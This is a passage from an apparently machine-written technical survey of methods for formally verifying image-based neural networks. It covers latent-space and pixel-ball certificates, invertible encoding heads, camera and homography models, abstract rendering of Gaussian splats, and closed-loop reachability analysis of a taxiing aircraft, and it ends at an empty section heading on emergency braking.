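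The method in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) starts from an encoder's guess and then adjusts the values inside the generator's early layers. This can match the photograph more closely, but there may be no latent vector that produces the adjusted image, in which case a certificate over latent vectors doesn't cover it.

For small generators, a verifier can find the generated image closest to a real one. Katz and colleagues did this for each real runway image because they thought the generator was unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. They kept the aircraft's position and heading fixed during the search, so the closest image has the same correct answer as the real one.

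Flow models have an exact inverse, so they need no search to find an image's latent vector. As *Solving Inverse Problems with a Flow-based Noise Model* (2020) explains, a flow can represent images unlike its training data, though it gives them a lower probability. But a real image's latent vector can still lie outside the certified region. For example, if the region is a segment between the latent vectors of two photographs, a flow reproduces both photographs exactly, but the latent vector of a real photograph of an intermediate pose may not lie on the segment.

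### When the certificate transfers

Let M be the lowest margin that the verifier has proved for the generated images, and let L be the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between images. If a real image x is within r of some generated image G(z), with z in the certified region, then

m(x) ≥ m(G(z)) − L·‖x − G(z)‖ ≥ M − Lr

The classifier is therefore correct on x whenever r < M/L, provided that x and G(z) have the same correct label. This holds even if z isn't the best latent vector, but a poor search gives a larger r, which may be too large for the proof to transfer.

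In the two-pixel example, M = 0.4 and L = 2, so the error must be below 0.2 per pixel. Suppose the real image is (0.30, 0.62). If an encoder returns t = 0, the reconstruction is (0.10, 0.50), the error is 0.20, and the certificate doesn't transfer. Inversion gives t = 0.16, which produces (0.26, 0.66) and reduces the error to 0.04. The inequality then guarantees a margin of at least 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32, which equals the real image's margin.

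Photographs are harder because small errors add up over many pixels. One of Hanspal and Lomuscio's generators for 64×64 colour faces had a root mean square error of 0.051 on a scale from −1 to 1. If that error is averaged over all 12,288 colour values, the Euclidean distance between the generated and real images is about 5.7, so the margin would have to exceed 5.7L.

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) also gives a guaranteed error bound for a whole latent box. It uses bound propagation to compute a range for each generated pixel, and the largest possible error is the distance from the real value to the farther end of that range. If the real value is 0.3 and the range is 0.2 to 0.45, the error is at most 0.15. The bound covers every image in the box, so a larger box gives a larger bound, whereas the transfer inequality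 needs only one nearby image.

Pixel distance is a crude measure of whether two images differ in a way that matters to the network. For the generator that Katz and colleagues chose in the runway experiments, the worst-matched image differed from the real one by a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that a generated image has to match the real one only in what the controller responds to. They train their generator so that its images lead to the same control action as the real ones, and they weight each pixel by how much covering its surroundings changes that action. The difference in the network's output then replaces Lr in the inequality. But the generator suits only one controller, so retraining the controller may require a new generator.

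The inequality is useful for photographs that nobody has taken yet, since an existing photograph can be checked by running the classifier on it. For future photographs, r has to come from an estimate of coverage across the whole population of images.

### Adding a pixel ball to the latent region

A verifier can avoid calculating L by proving the property for the generated images and everything close to them:

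f(G(z) + p) is correct for every z in Z and every p whose entries are all between −r and r

The certificate then directly covers any real image within r of a generated one. This can succeed where the inequality fails, because the inequality applies the worst-case sensitivity L everywhere, while a verifier bounds how the classifier behaves on these particular images.

The pixel ball adds an input for every pixel value. The taxiing problem would go from 4 inputs to 132, and a problem with a generator of 64×64 colour images would gain 12,288. A verifier can still split only the latent inputs and keep the pixel ball whole. The ball then lowers a linear lower bound on the margin by r times the sum of the absolute pixel coefficients. It also leaves more ReLU neurons undecided, which loosens the bounds further.

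*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly proofs can become infeasible as inputs are added. It covers networks that compress messages before sending them. One tool proved half of the properties with 16 latent dimensions, 13 with 32, and one with 64. An attack found slightly fewer violations as the dimension grew (106, then 95, then 91), so most of the properties the tool could no longer prove were probably undecided rather than violated.

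In 2021 Katz and colleagues left the combination of generated changes and pixel noise to future work. In 2026 Abu Zaid and colleagues proved a global property that covers both for a small part of their latent region.

### Keeping the generator out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio remove the reconstruction from the argument altogether. They divide the classifier into early layers F, which compute features, and a task head H, which turns the features into an answer. After F they attach an invertible encoding head E, so the latent vector of an image x is E(F(x)). The verifier then has to prove that

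H(E⁻¹(z)) is correct for every z in Z

The proof covers any real image x whose latent vector lies in Z. Since E is invertible, E⁻¹ recovers the features F(x) exactly from that vector, and the classifier's output on x is H(F(x)), so there is no r to estimate. If F maps several images to the same features, the classifier gives them all the same output, so a lossy F doesn't weaken the proof.

In the two-pixel example, let F compute the second pixel minus the first, and let E double the result. Let Z run from 0.6 to 1. Applying E⁻¹ gives differences from 0.3 to 0.5, all of which are positive, so the property holds. The real image (0.30, 0.62) has the latent value 0.64, so the certificate covers it even though the brightness generator can't produce it. The earlier lamp image, (0.55, 0.5), has the latent value −0.1, which is outside Z. A program could detect this before relying on the certificate.

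The generator is still needed to train the latent space and to draw counterexamples. A single-layer encoding head was enough for good reconstructions. The head's output must have as many entries as its input, so the latent dimension depends on where the classifier is cut.

This method doesn't guarantee that the intended images have latent vectors in Z. A segment has no thickness, so the latent vector of a real intermediate view will almost never lie exactly on it. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the distance from such vectors to the segment and found that most were fairly close. They describe this distance as the latent-space counterpart of the pixel distance that Katz and colleagues measured. A box around the segment could include these vectors, but Hanspal and Lomuscio's proofs succeeded only for very small boxes.

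### Segment results and spurious counterexamples

The main experiment tested whether a gender classifier's output stays the same as a head turns between a photograph and its mirror image. Hanspal and Lomuscio ran 100 queries on 64×64 images, using the same verifier for composed networks and the invertible head.

| What the verifier analysed | Activations | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Average time per proof |
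|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper generator and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-style generator and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Invertible head, 32 dimensions | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Invertible head, 392 dimensions | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The method also worked with much larger classifiers, because the proof does not cover most of their layers. For ResNet-18 classifiers, it proved 96 of 100 queries on traffic signs and 94 of 100 on 3D objects, taking about two seconds per query.

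The invertible head is clearly faster, but the two methods test different sets of images, so 99 proofs against 61 doesn't show that it made the verifier better at proving the same property. The small generator left no queries undecided, so in 39 cases it produced an image that the classifier got wrong. The invertible head's set is also easier to verify by construction. If E⁻¹ and H were both linear, the margin would change linearly along the segment, and a classifier that was right at both ends would be right everywhere between them. The 32-dimensional version is close to this case, since its proof involves only one layer of activations.

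Counterexamples are less reliable with this method. A counterexample is a latent vector z for which H(E⁻¹(z)) is wrong, but there may be no image that produces those features. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore generated an image from each counterexample and ran the full classifier on it. If the classifier labelled the image correctly, they counted the counterexample as spurious and searched nearby for a valid one.

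| Images | Valid at first | Valid after local search | Median steps, local search | Median steps, search from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 34% | 100% | 2.75 | 174 |
| Traffic signs | 85% | 92% | 11 | 385 |
| Clothing | 70% | 96% | 9.6 | 150 |

Even the spurious counterexamples were therefore good places to start a search. These percentages may be based on few cases, since the invertible heads refuted at most 12 of 100 queries in any of the face experiments. A composed network doesn't produce spurious counterexamples, because its counterexamples always correspond to generated images that the classifier gets wrong.

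### The network's role in its own test

With an invertible head, the classifier's early layers help define the region used to test it. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that one can regard F followed by E as an independent encoder, and E⁻¹ as a substitute for the generator followed by F that takes little computation. On this view, the proof has the same structure as one for a composed network.

The reply is convincing about the proof, but not about the labels. Suppose F ignores the number on a speed-limit sign, so signs for 30 and 80 have the same features. A region around the 30 sign then also contains the 80 sign, and the verifier can prove that the classifier outputs "30" for both. An independent generator would also miss some differences, but these are less likely to be the ones the classifier misses.

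Reconstructions offer a partial check. If the generator can redraw the correct number from the latent vector, F must have kept that information. The root mean square error was between 0.02 and 0.06 for most of the invertible heads, but it was 0.23 for 128×128 faces with a 64-dimensional head, and the verifier still proved 95 of 100 queries there. The verifier can therefore prove most queries even when the reconstructions are too poor to show what the region contains.

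### A classifier built on the latent space

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) avoids needing an inverse by training a new classifier that takes latent vectors as input. In its framework, AuditAI, the generator and the classifier share an encoder. The verifier bounds only the rest of the classifier, which has five fully connected layers. A proof covers every real image whose latent vector lies in the verified region. The classifier can't use information that the encoder loses, so the loss limits accuracy but leaves no gap in the proof.

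For ImageNet photographs, Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a GAN that comes with an encoder. For chest X-rays, faces and towers, they trained encoders to invert existing GANs. They also trained each classifier to have good worst-case bounds, which Hanspal and Lomuscio's method doesn't require.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues report the verified error, the share of test images for which the verifier can't prove the correct answer throughout the region. For pneumonia in X-rays, it was 2% at a latent radius of 0.5, 12% at 1 and 43% at 2. For 100 ImageNet classes, it rose from 20% at a radius of 0.005 to 89% at 0.02. They say that AuditAI tolerates larger image changes than training against pixel noise at the same "verified accuracy of 88%", but their results list 0.88 as the error. The comparison is therefore between two classifiers for which the verifier proved the correct answer on only 12% of test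 images.

One experiment tested whether the certificates carry over to changes made directly to the pixels. When the brightness of tower photographs was altered, 96 of 1,000 certified images were open to attack at a radius of 0.5, and 85 of 1,000 at 1.5. The paper presents this as evidence that the certificates are robust, but it also means that up to one in ten didn't carry over, presumably because some brightened images had latent vectors outside the region. The true number may be lower, since the verifier used to decide which images were open to attack was incomplete.

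AuditAI also includes a check for use after deployment. The user encodes a new image and sees whether the relevant latent entry, such as the one for pose, falls within an approved range. This check is weaker than the certificates. Each certificate applies around one particular image, with the other latent entries held fixed, but the approved range is an average of the ranges for all training images, widened by a standard deviation at each end. A new image can therefore pass the check without lying in any certified region.

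### Measuring how far real latent vectors move

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, directly measure whether real images stay inside the region. Their system controls a simulated robot arm from camera images. A fixed visual encoder reduces each image to 32 latent values, and a small network turns these into movements. They move the camera by up to 1 millimetre along each axis and rotate it by up to 1 degree about each axis. They prove a bound on how much the robot's commands can change if no latent value shifts by more than r.

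They chose r to cover the shift in 95% of 180 sampled states. In later tests, a group of 16 states counted as covered only if the shift stayed within r for all 16. Between 76% and 100% of the groups were covered, depending on the random seed. The proved limit held in every covered group, as it should, but it isn't guaranteed for the others.

The limit was also loose. Even after training designed to tighten it, the proved range of commands was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack could find. Without that training, it was more than 500 times as wide. Huang and colleagues therefore base their main guarantee on conformal prediction, using 200 calibration runs. At the 99% level, the training reduced the median limit on command changes from 0.191 to 0.111.

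They note that a deterministic link from camera movements to latent shifts would bring the method closer to an end-to-end guarantee. Establishing that link would require computing bounds on the large visual encoder, which they set out to avoid.

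## Camera and rendering models in place of learned generators

A generator can be a formula, like the brightness generator in the two-pixel example, rather than a trained network. Formulas can also describe how a camera turns a known scene into an image. A verifier can bound these formulas much as it bounds a network's layers, and they need no training data. But whoever writes the formula has to specify the scene, the light, the lens and the sensor, and the certificate holds only if that description is right.

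### Brightness, blur and rotation

The simplest formulas are linear in their settings. Changing the contrast by a factor c and the brightness by b turns a pixel value x into

0.5 + c(x − 0.5) + b

For a given photograph, x is a constant, so bound propagation handles this step exactly. Keeping the result between 0 and 1 takes two ReLUs per pixel.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the grid of weights is called a filter. Suppose a pixel of 0.8 sits between two pixels of 0.2. An even average of the three is 0.4, so a blur of strength t, from 0 to 1, gives 0.8 − 0.4t, which is again linear. A verifier can also take the weights as inputs. A 3 by 3 filter has only nine, and allowing any non-negative weights that sum to 1 covers small blurs in every direction. This range also includes shifting the whole image by one pixel, by putting all the weight on one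 neighbour, so a specification meant only for blur needs tighter limits.

Rotation is harder because it moves the picture across the pixel grid. To find a pixel's new value, a program works backwards to the point in the original image that the pixel now shows. This point usually falls between four pixels, with values p₁ and p₂ above and p₃ and p₄ below. If it lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down, bilinear interpolation gives

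(1 − a)(1 − b)p₁ + a(1 − b)p₂ + (1 − a)b·p₃ + ab·p₄

As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc and passes from one group of four pixels to the next. At 100 pixels from the centre, a rotation of 5° moves it by 8.7 pixels, so the value can rise and fall several times. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) credits Balunovic and colleagues with linking, in 2019, the settings of such two-dimensional transformations to bounds on pixel values, and with a method for verifying the interpolation step.

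All of these formulas start from a real photograph, so there is no reconstruction error when the change is zero. Errors appear as the change grows. For example, a brighter sun also deepens shadows, but adding b to every pixel does not.

### Moving the camera in front of a flat surface

Durand and colleagues extend this approach from flat rotations to movements of the camera. They use homographies, which are the formulas that relate two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. Let x be a pixel's horizontal distance from the image centre and f the camera's focal length, both in pixels. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel shows the point that was previously at

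x₀ = f · (f sin ψ + x cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ)

With f = 100 and ψ = 5°, the pixel at the centre shows a point 8.7 pixels away, while a pixel at x = 50 shows one 11.4 pixels away. The denominator, which in-plane rotations and shears lack, causes this uneven stretching and gives the image its perspective.

Each pixel's value is then a curve over the range of camera movements, and the verifier needs straight lines above and below it. Durand and colleagues adapt a method that Batten and colleagues published in 2024:

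1. Sample the curve and fit a lower bound made of a few straight pieces, as close to the samples as possible. It may still cross the curve between samples.
2. Compute a limit L on how fast the difference between the bound and the curve can change, using the derivatives of the homography and of the interpolation.
3. Search for the largest violation, meaning the greatest height of the bound above the curve. On an interval of length w whose ends have violations of J₁ and J₂, no violation can exceed (J₁ + J₂)/2 + Lw/2. Split any interval where this figure is more than a tolerance ε above the worst violation found so far.
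4. Lower the bound by the worst violation plus ε, which makes it sound.

Suppose the violations at the ends of an interval 0.2° wide are 0.01 and 0.03, and L is 0.3 per degree. The violation inside could reach 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. If the largest violation found so far is 0.03 and ε is 0.01, the search has to split this interval. The same procedure gives an upper bound, and the program computes both bounds for every pixel.

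The paper reports run times up to 89% shorter and bounds up to 7% tighter than with Batten and colleagues' method. Both figures come from rotations within the image plane, because the older method can't handle perspective. For rotations of up to 5° on small colour photographs, the time per image fell from 910 to 99 seconds, but the bounds were only 1% tighter. For rotations of up to 20°, the bounds were 7% tighter and the time fell by 40%.

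The next table shows the percentage of images for which the verifier proved that camera motion can't change the classifier's answer. Rotations range from 0° to 5° and translations from 0 to 1 metre.

| Camera motion | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
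| Vertical | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues conclude that some of these networks are systematically weak against camera motion, but the percentages don't quite establish this. The verifier they used is complete only for the set of images between the pixel bounds. As in the earlier examples, that set includes images that no camera movement produces, and some proofs may have failed only because of those images. The verifier also timed out on 178 of the traffic-sign problems.

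Another test used a classifier, not trained for robustness, that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The verifier certified 16% of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°.

The method assumes a known lens and unchanged lighting. For translations, it also assumes that everything in view lies on one flat surface. Pure rotations about the camera's centre don't need this assumption, because the formula holds for a scene of any shape. Any movement can bring things into view that the original photograph didn't show, and the program has to fill the gap. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, the method certified 34% of images when the program filled the gap with black, and 42% when it reflected the edge of the photograph.

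### Certified pose estimation from a known object

If an object's shape is known exactly, the formula can produce its image from any camera position without a starting photograph. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use such a model to solve the reverse problem. Given one image of a runway marking or road sign, they compute a set of camera poses (three coordinates and three angles each) that is guaranteed to contain the true pose.

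The method models the object as a collection of flat polygons and the image as a grid of pixels that are either on or off. The images come from an event-based camera, which registers changes in brightness and so picks out edges well. The core of the method is the projection rule for a pinhole camera with focal length f in pixels: a corner X metres to the side and Z metres away appears fX/Z pixels from the image centre. With f = 250 and X = 0.3, the corner appears between 25 and 37.5 pixels from the centre if Z is between 2 and 3 metres. If the image shows it at 30 pixels, give or take half a pixel, Z must be between 2.46 and 2.54 metres.

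With six unknowns instead of one, the work splits into two stages. Before deployment, a program divides the range of poses into boxes and bounds where each corner can appear in the image for every pose in a box. It encloses the sines and cosines of the angles with simple functions plus an error term, and tracks how each corner's position depends on the pose. When an image arrives, the program discards every box that can't account for all the pixels that are on. In the remaining boxes, each corner must lie on one of those pixels, which puts linear constraints on the pose.

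In simulated landings, the computed set contained the true pose for all 100 random poses tested with each of three markings. For the runway number 30, the set filled 0.16% of the range on average and took 2.8 seconds to compute, after nearly two hours of preparation. The set also contained the true pose for all 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign, where a motion-capture system measured the true poses. These sets filled 5.5% of the range for raw images and 1.2% after basic noise removal.

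These percentages make the estimates look tighter than they are because they are fractions of a six-dimensional volume. A box that spans 48% of the range in every dimension fills 0.48⁶, or about 1.2%, of the volume, and one that fills 0.16% spans about a third of the range in each dimension. The sets may be much narrower in some directions than in others, but the volume alone doesn't show this.

The guarantee holds only if the object is clearly visible and matches its description, sensor noise produces at most a fixed number of wrong pixels, and noise never turns off pixels along the object's edges. For the real images, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff set the limit at 1% of all pixels after examining the noise level. Their method contains no neural network, so it is an alternative to a learned pose estimator and doesn't certify one.

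### Geometric generative models

Santa Cruz, Elfar and colleagues (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, keep the neural network and try to bound its error. Their geometric generative model is the same kind of camera formula, arranged as a network whose weights come from the camera's specifications and the object's dimensions. To decide whether a pixel lies inside a polygon, the model computes one number per edge, whose sign shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which happens exactly when the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3 and 1, both totals are 6 and the pixel is inside, but if they are 2, −3 and 1, the totals are 6 and 0 and the pixel is outside. The model computes each absolute value with a pair of ReLUs.

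This model generates the training images for a pose estimator and then a test image for every pose on a regular grid. The claimed bound on the estimator's error is

(δ + η)(L_G·L_N + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L_G limits how fast the generated image changes as the camera moves, and L_N limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. δ is the largest distance between two poses that give the same image. For the slow-vehicle sign, the largest error over 1.58 million grid poses was 375.4 mm, so the bound is 50 × 1.165 + 375.4 = 433.7 mm. For a scaled-down set of runway markings, the bound is 2,033 mm.

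The runway bound is too loose to be useful. The camera's position varies by up to 600 mm either way in two directions and 1,400 mm in the third. If the error is the straight-line distance, an estimator that always output the centre of this region would be off by at most 1,637 mm. For the sign, the same kind of constant estimate would be off by at most about 816 mm, so the bound there does give some information about the network.

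The proof also has a gap. A pixel that is either on or off can flip after an arbitrarily small camera movement, so no finite L_G can hold everywhere unless the image is the same at every pose. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L_G to 1. They also set δ to 0 because no two grid poses produced the same image, although they explain that poses very close together must produce the same one. They have established the error only at the grid poses, and their large synthetic tests don't cover the poses in between because the test poses came from the same grid. The pose boxes of Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff have no gaps, and a similar enclosure could bound which pixels flip between neighbouring grid points.

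The geometric model itself is more convincing. Santa Cruz and colleagues compared its drawings of the sign with real camera images and found that the corners were off by at most about 3 pixels in a 640-by-480 image. The formula also draws the object from exactly the pose it receives, so the label is correct by construction, which a learned generator does not guarantee.

### Interval images and abstract rendering

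Black and white polygons are enough to model a sign, but a vehicle's camera sees a whole scene, which Habeeb and colleagues (2024) model with coloured triangles to bound the possible views. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the earlier method computes where each triangle can appear, and at what depth, as the camera moves within a region. The method then merges the triangles by depth into an interval image, which gives a range of red, green and blue values for every pixel. The camera may change position but not direction.

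Li and colleagues do the same for Gaussian splats, which can represent real places in much more detail. A splat is a soft, semi-transparent coloured blob, and a program fits hundreds of thousands of them to photographs of a scene. To compute the colour of one pixel, a renderer

1. converts each splat's position and shape from scene coordinates to camera coordinates
2. projects the splat onto the image as a flat, blurred ellipse
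3. computes the splat's opacity at the pixel, which falls off with distance from the ellipse's centre
4. blends the colours from front to back, so that nearer splats partly hide those behind them

Abstract rendering takes a range of camera poses as input instead of a single pose. Linear bound propagation through the first two steps gives bounds on each splat's position in the image and its shape.

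The third step requires the inverse of a matrix that describes the ellipse. For a long, thin splat, this matrix is close to having no inverse, so small uncertainties in the matrix become large ones in its inverse. In one example, an entry between 0.316 and 0.320 led to an entry between 38 and 52 in the inverse. Li and colleagues expand the inverse as a series around the middle of the range and bound the terms they leave out. The series needs only additions and multiplications. For a single number 1 + d between 0.8 and 1.2, the series is 1/(1 + d) ≈ 1 − d + d², with an error of at most 0.01. They also retrained one scene with a penalty on thin splats, which tightened the bounds considerably.

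The fourth step is difficult because the depth order can change as the camera moves. For example, a red and a blue splat may each have an opacity of 0.8, with either one in front. The front splat contributes 0.8 of its colour and the one behind contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A verifier that bounds the front and back positions separately allows for the same colour in both, so its upper bound is 0.96 for red and also for blue. With more colours, the upper bound moves towards white.

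Li and colleagues avoid sorting. For each splat, they multiply its contribution by (1 − opacity) for every other splat that is in front of it. The red value is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.8s), where s is 1 if blue is in front and 0 if not

This lies between 0.16 and 0.8, which is the exact range. For a single pose, the result is the same as with sorting, but each splat now counts only once. In a test with three splats, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and sampling found values up to 0.574.

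The output is a pair of images, one with the lowest possible value of every pixel and one with the highest. The table gives results for five scenes, with distances in each scene's own units. The gap is the distance between the upper and lower colours, averaged over all pixels. It is 0 if every pixel's colour is known exactly and 1.73 if every pixel could be anything from black to white.

| Scene | Splats | Camera position | Image size | Time | Proved gap | Gap found by sampling |
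|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 on each axis | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±2 on one axis | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Garden | 524,407 | ±0.05 on one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 on each axis | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5 on each axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |

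The scenes are large, but the bounds are loose. The proved gap is about 3 to 14 times the sampled one, although the sampled gap may be too small because sampling can miss extreme views. In the garden scene, the bounds allow most of the possible colour range, so a verifier could prove little about a network that takes these images as input. Dividing the camera range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. For a wider camera range in the pine-tree scene, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

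Li and colleagues also compared their method with interval images on two scenes at 49 by 49 pixels. Their method was 1.3 to 17 times as fast and could handle changes in the camera's direction. Its largest pixel gap was usually smaller, but its average gap was the same or larger. In one pine-tree view, the average was 0.24, against 0.05 for interval images. Their claim that the method preserves precision is therefore only partly true.

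A verifier can then pass these pixel ranges through the network under test. In a second paper titled *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for networks that classify images or estimate poses. They aim to map the camera poses and scene configurations for which the network is reliably correct.

### Assumptions and measurable errors

A learned generator and a written model can both be wrong, but a written model's assumptions are easier to list.

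| Image model | Scene geometry | Textures and lighting | Lens and sensor | Error to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, blur and rotation formulas | Unchanged | From one photograph, altered by the formula | Those of the photograph | Difference from a photograph taken after the real change |
| Homography | One flat surface, for translations | From one photograph, with fixed lighting | Known focal length, distortion removed | Difference from a photograph taken at a second known pose |
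| Polygon camera model | Exact shape of one object | None, since pixels are on or off | Calibrated camera, limited noise, reliable edges | Distance between predicted and observed corners |
| Interval image | Triangles | Colours stored with the triangles | Known camera, fixed direction | Difference from photographs at known positions |
| Abstract rendering | Fitted splats | Colours fitted to photographs | Known camera, no noise | Difference from photographs left out of the fitting |
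| Learned generator | Learned from training images | Learned from training images | Learned from training images | Reconstruction error on held-out images |

For a single object or place, a user can check most of these entries on site by measuring a sign with a ruler, finding the focal length with a calibration pattern, and comparing a splat scene with photographs taken from surveyed positions. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff's method can use such measurements in the proof, because it accepts ranges for the camera parameters and the object's dimensions as well as for the pose. If the focal length is known only to within 1%, a corner predicted at 30 pixels from the centre could be off by 0.3 pixels, and the enclosure grows to allow for it. A learned generator's weights have no physical units, so the error measured on one held-out image doesn't provide a tolerance for the next image.

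A small geometric error can be large in pixel distance. If an edge 200 pixels long is 3 pixels out of place, about 600 pixels are wrong. A pixel-distance ball large enough to cover this error would also include images with similar changes to any 600 pixels. Treating the edge's position as uncertain covers the error with far fewer extra images.

None of these measurements detects a change that happens later. A splat scene fitted to photographs from a dry afternoon contains that afternoon's shadows and no puddles. Li and colleagues can vary the colour, position and opacity of chosen splats, and they computed bounds for trees that shift by a metre or become redder. But someone has to anticipate and describe each such change, whereas a generator trained on a year of photographs may learn rain, glare and worn paint without anyone specifying them. The splat scene also covers only one place, so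 a certificate for one airport doesn't extend to another, which would need its own photographs and proof.

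## Replacing the camera with a generator in closed-loop verification

A vehicle's controller acts on one image after another, and each action changes the next image. A steering error that may be harmless alone can take an aircraft off the runway when similar errors follow in the same direction, so certifying the network's answers on single images is not enough. Closed-loop verification covers the whole motion and might prove, for example, that an aircraft stays on the runway from every starting position in a given range. No formula gives the images a real camera would take along the way, so the verifier replaces the camera with a generator, called a perception surrogate.

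### From images to reachable states

The surrogate G(s, z) draws what the camera would see in the physical state s, which might be a position and a heading. The latent vector z represents everything else that affects the image. The controller C turns the image into an action u, and a known formula f gives the next state:

u = C(G(s, z))

next state = f(s, u)

The generator followed by the controller is a composed network with inputs s and z. In the taxiing study by Katz and colleagues, it has 4 inputs, while the controller alone takes 128 pixels. With so few inputs, a verifier can use methods designed for controllers that read the state directly:

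1. Divide the range of states into a grid of cells.
2. For each cell, compute guaranteed limits on the action over every state in the cell and every z in the latent region.
3. Apply f to the limits of the cell and of the action. This gives a box that contains every possible next state.
4. Record every cell that the box overlaps as a possible successor.

The rest is a search through a finite list of cells. A forward search follows successors from the initial cells, which gives a set containing every state the system can reach. A backward search starts from the unsafe cells and repeatedly adds any cell with a successor already in the set. Cells it never adds are safe at all future times. Cells it does add are undecided, because the boxes are too large and some of these cells may also be safe.

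### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues studied a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The state consists of the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. An existing neural network estimates both from the image, and the steering angle is

φ = −0.74 × (estimate of p) − 0.44 × (estimate of θ)

With angles in degrees, an aircraft 5 metres off centre and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7° back towards the centre line. In a time step Δt, the state changes as follows:

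p → p + vΔt sin θ

θ → θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres.

Katz and colleagues took their 10,000 simulator images along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and up to 30° off course. For the proof, they used the distilled generator described earlier, which produces 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images. Its two latent numbers should capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They limited both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the ends of the full range.

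The grid had 128 by 128 cells (16,384 in total), each about 17 centimetres by 0.47°. For every cell, a branch-and-bound search found the smallest and largest possible steering angles.

The first property was that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line. The backward search proved this for every position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. It left cells undecided where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. In many of these cells the aircraft probably does leave the runway, because it has no time to turn.

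The second property was that the aircraft returns to the centre. Katz and colleagues started the forward search from all positions on the runway with heading errors below 10°. Within 16 seconds, the reachable set had shrunk to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing, so the aircraft stays there. This result doesn't imply the first, because the starting set includes aircraft at the edge of the runway that point outwards and cross it immediately.

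Both proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The equations of motion also assume constant speed and leave out wind and skidding.

### Composition and unrolling

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identified two reasons why this method overestimates the reachable set. To illustrate both, suppose a system's state is a single number x, the action is u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u.

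If x lies between 1 and 2, the next state lies between 0.5 and 1. The grid method bounds the action between −1 and −0.5, then adds these limits to those of x, which gives a range of 0 to 1.5. This range is three times as wide as the true one because the method pairs x = 2 with the action for x = 1. Composition removes this one-step error by treating the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as a single function. In the example, this simplifies x + u to 0.5x.

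The second error comes from rounding to whole cells. Suppose a cell runs from 0 to 1 and the next step halves the state. If the state lies between 0.5 and 1, the method rounds that range up to the whole cell, so after the step it obtains 0 to 0.5 instead of the true range, 0.25 to 0.5. Unrolling postpones the rounding by chaining several copies of the generator, controller and equations into one large network, each copy with its own latent vector. The verifier then bounds the state after several steps directly.

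For the aircraft, Cai and colleagues first added the equations of motion as an extra layer and ran α,β-CROWN. This failed because the initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they extended past 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They then switched to nnenum, which tracks exactly how a ReLU network's outputs depend on its inputs, and replaced the equations of motion with linear ones plus a bounded error. The table compares the results on the original grid.

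| Method | Cells reachable from one test cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grid method | 55 | 661 | – |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

A smaller final set means a tighter guarantee of how close the aircraft stays to the centre, but unrolling a second step took 77 times as long. The original method had already proved that the aircraft returns to the centre, so the extra precision helps mainly on harder versions of the problem. When Cai and colleagues doubled the length and width of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method failed and both new ones succeeded.

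### The emergency braking benchmark

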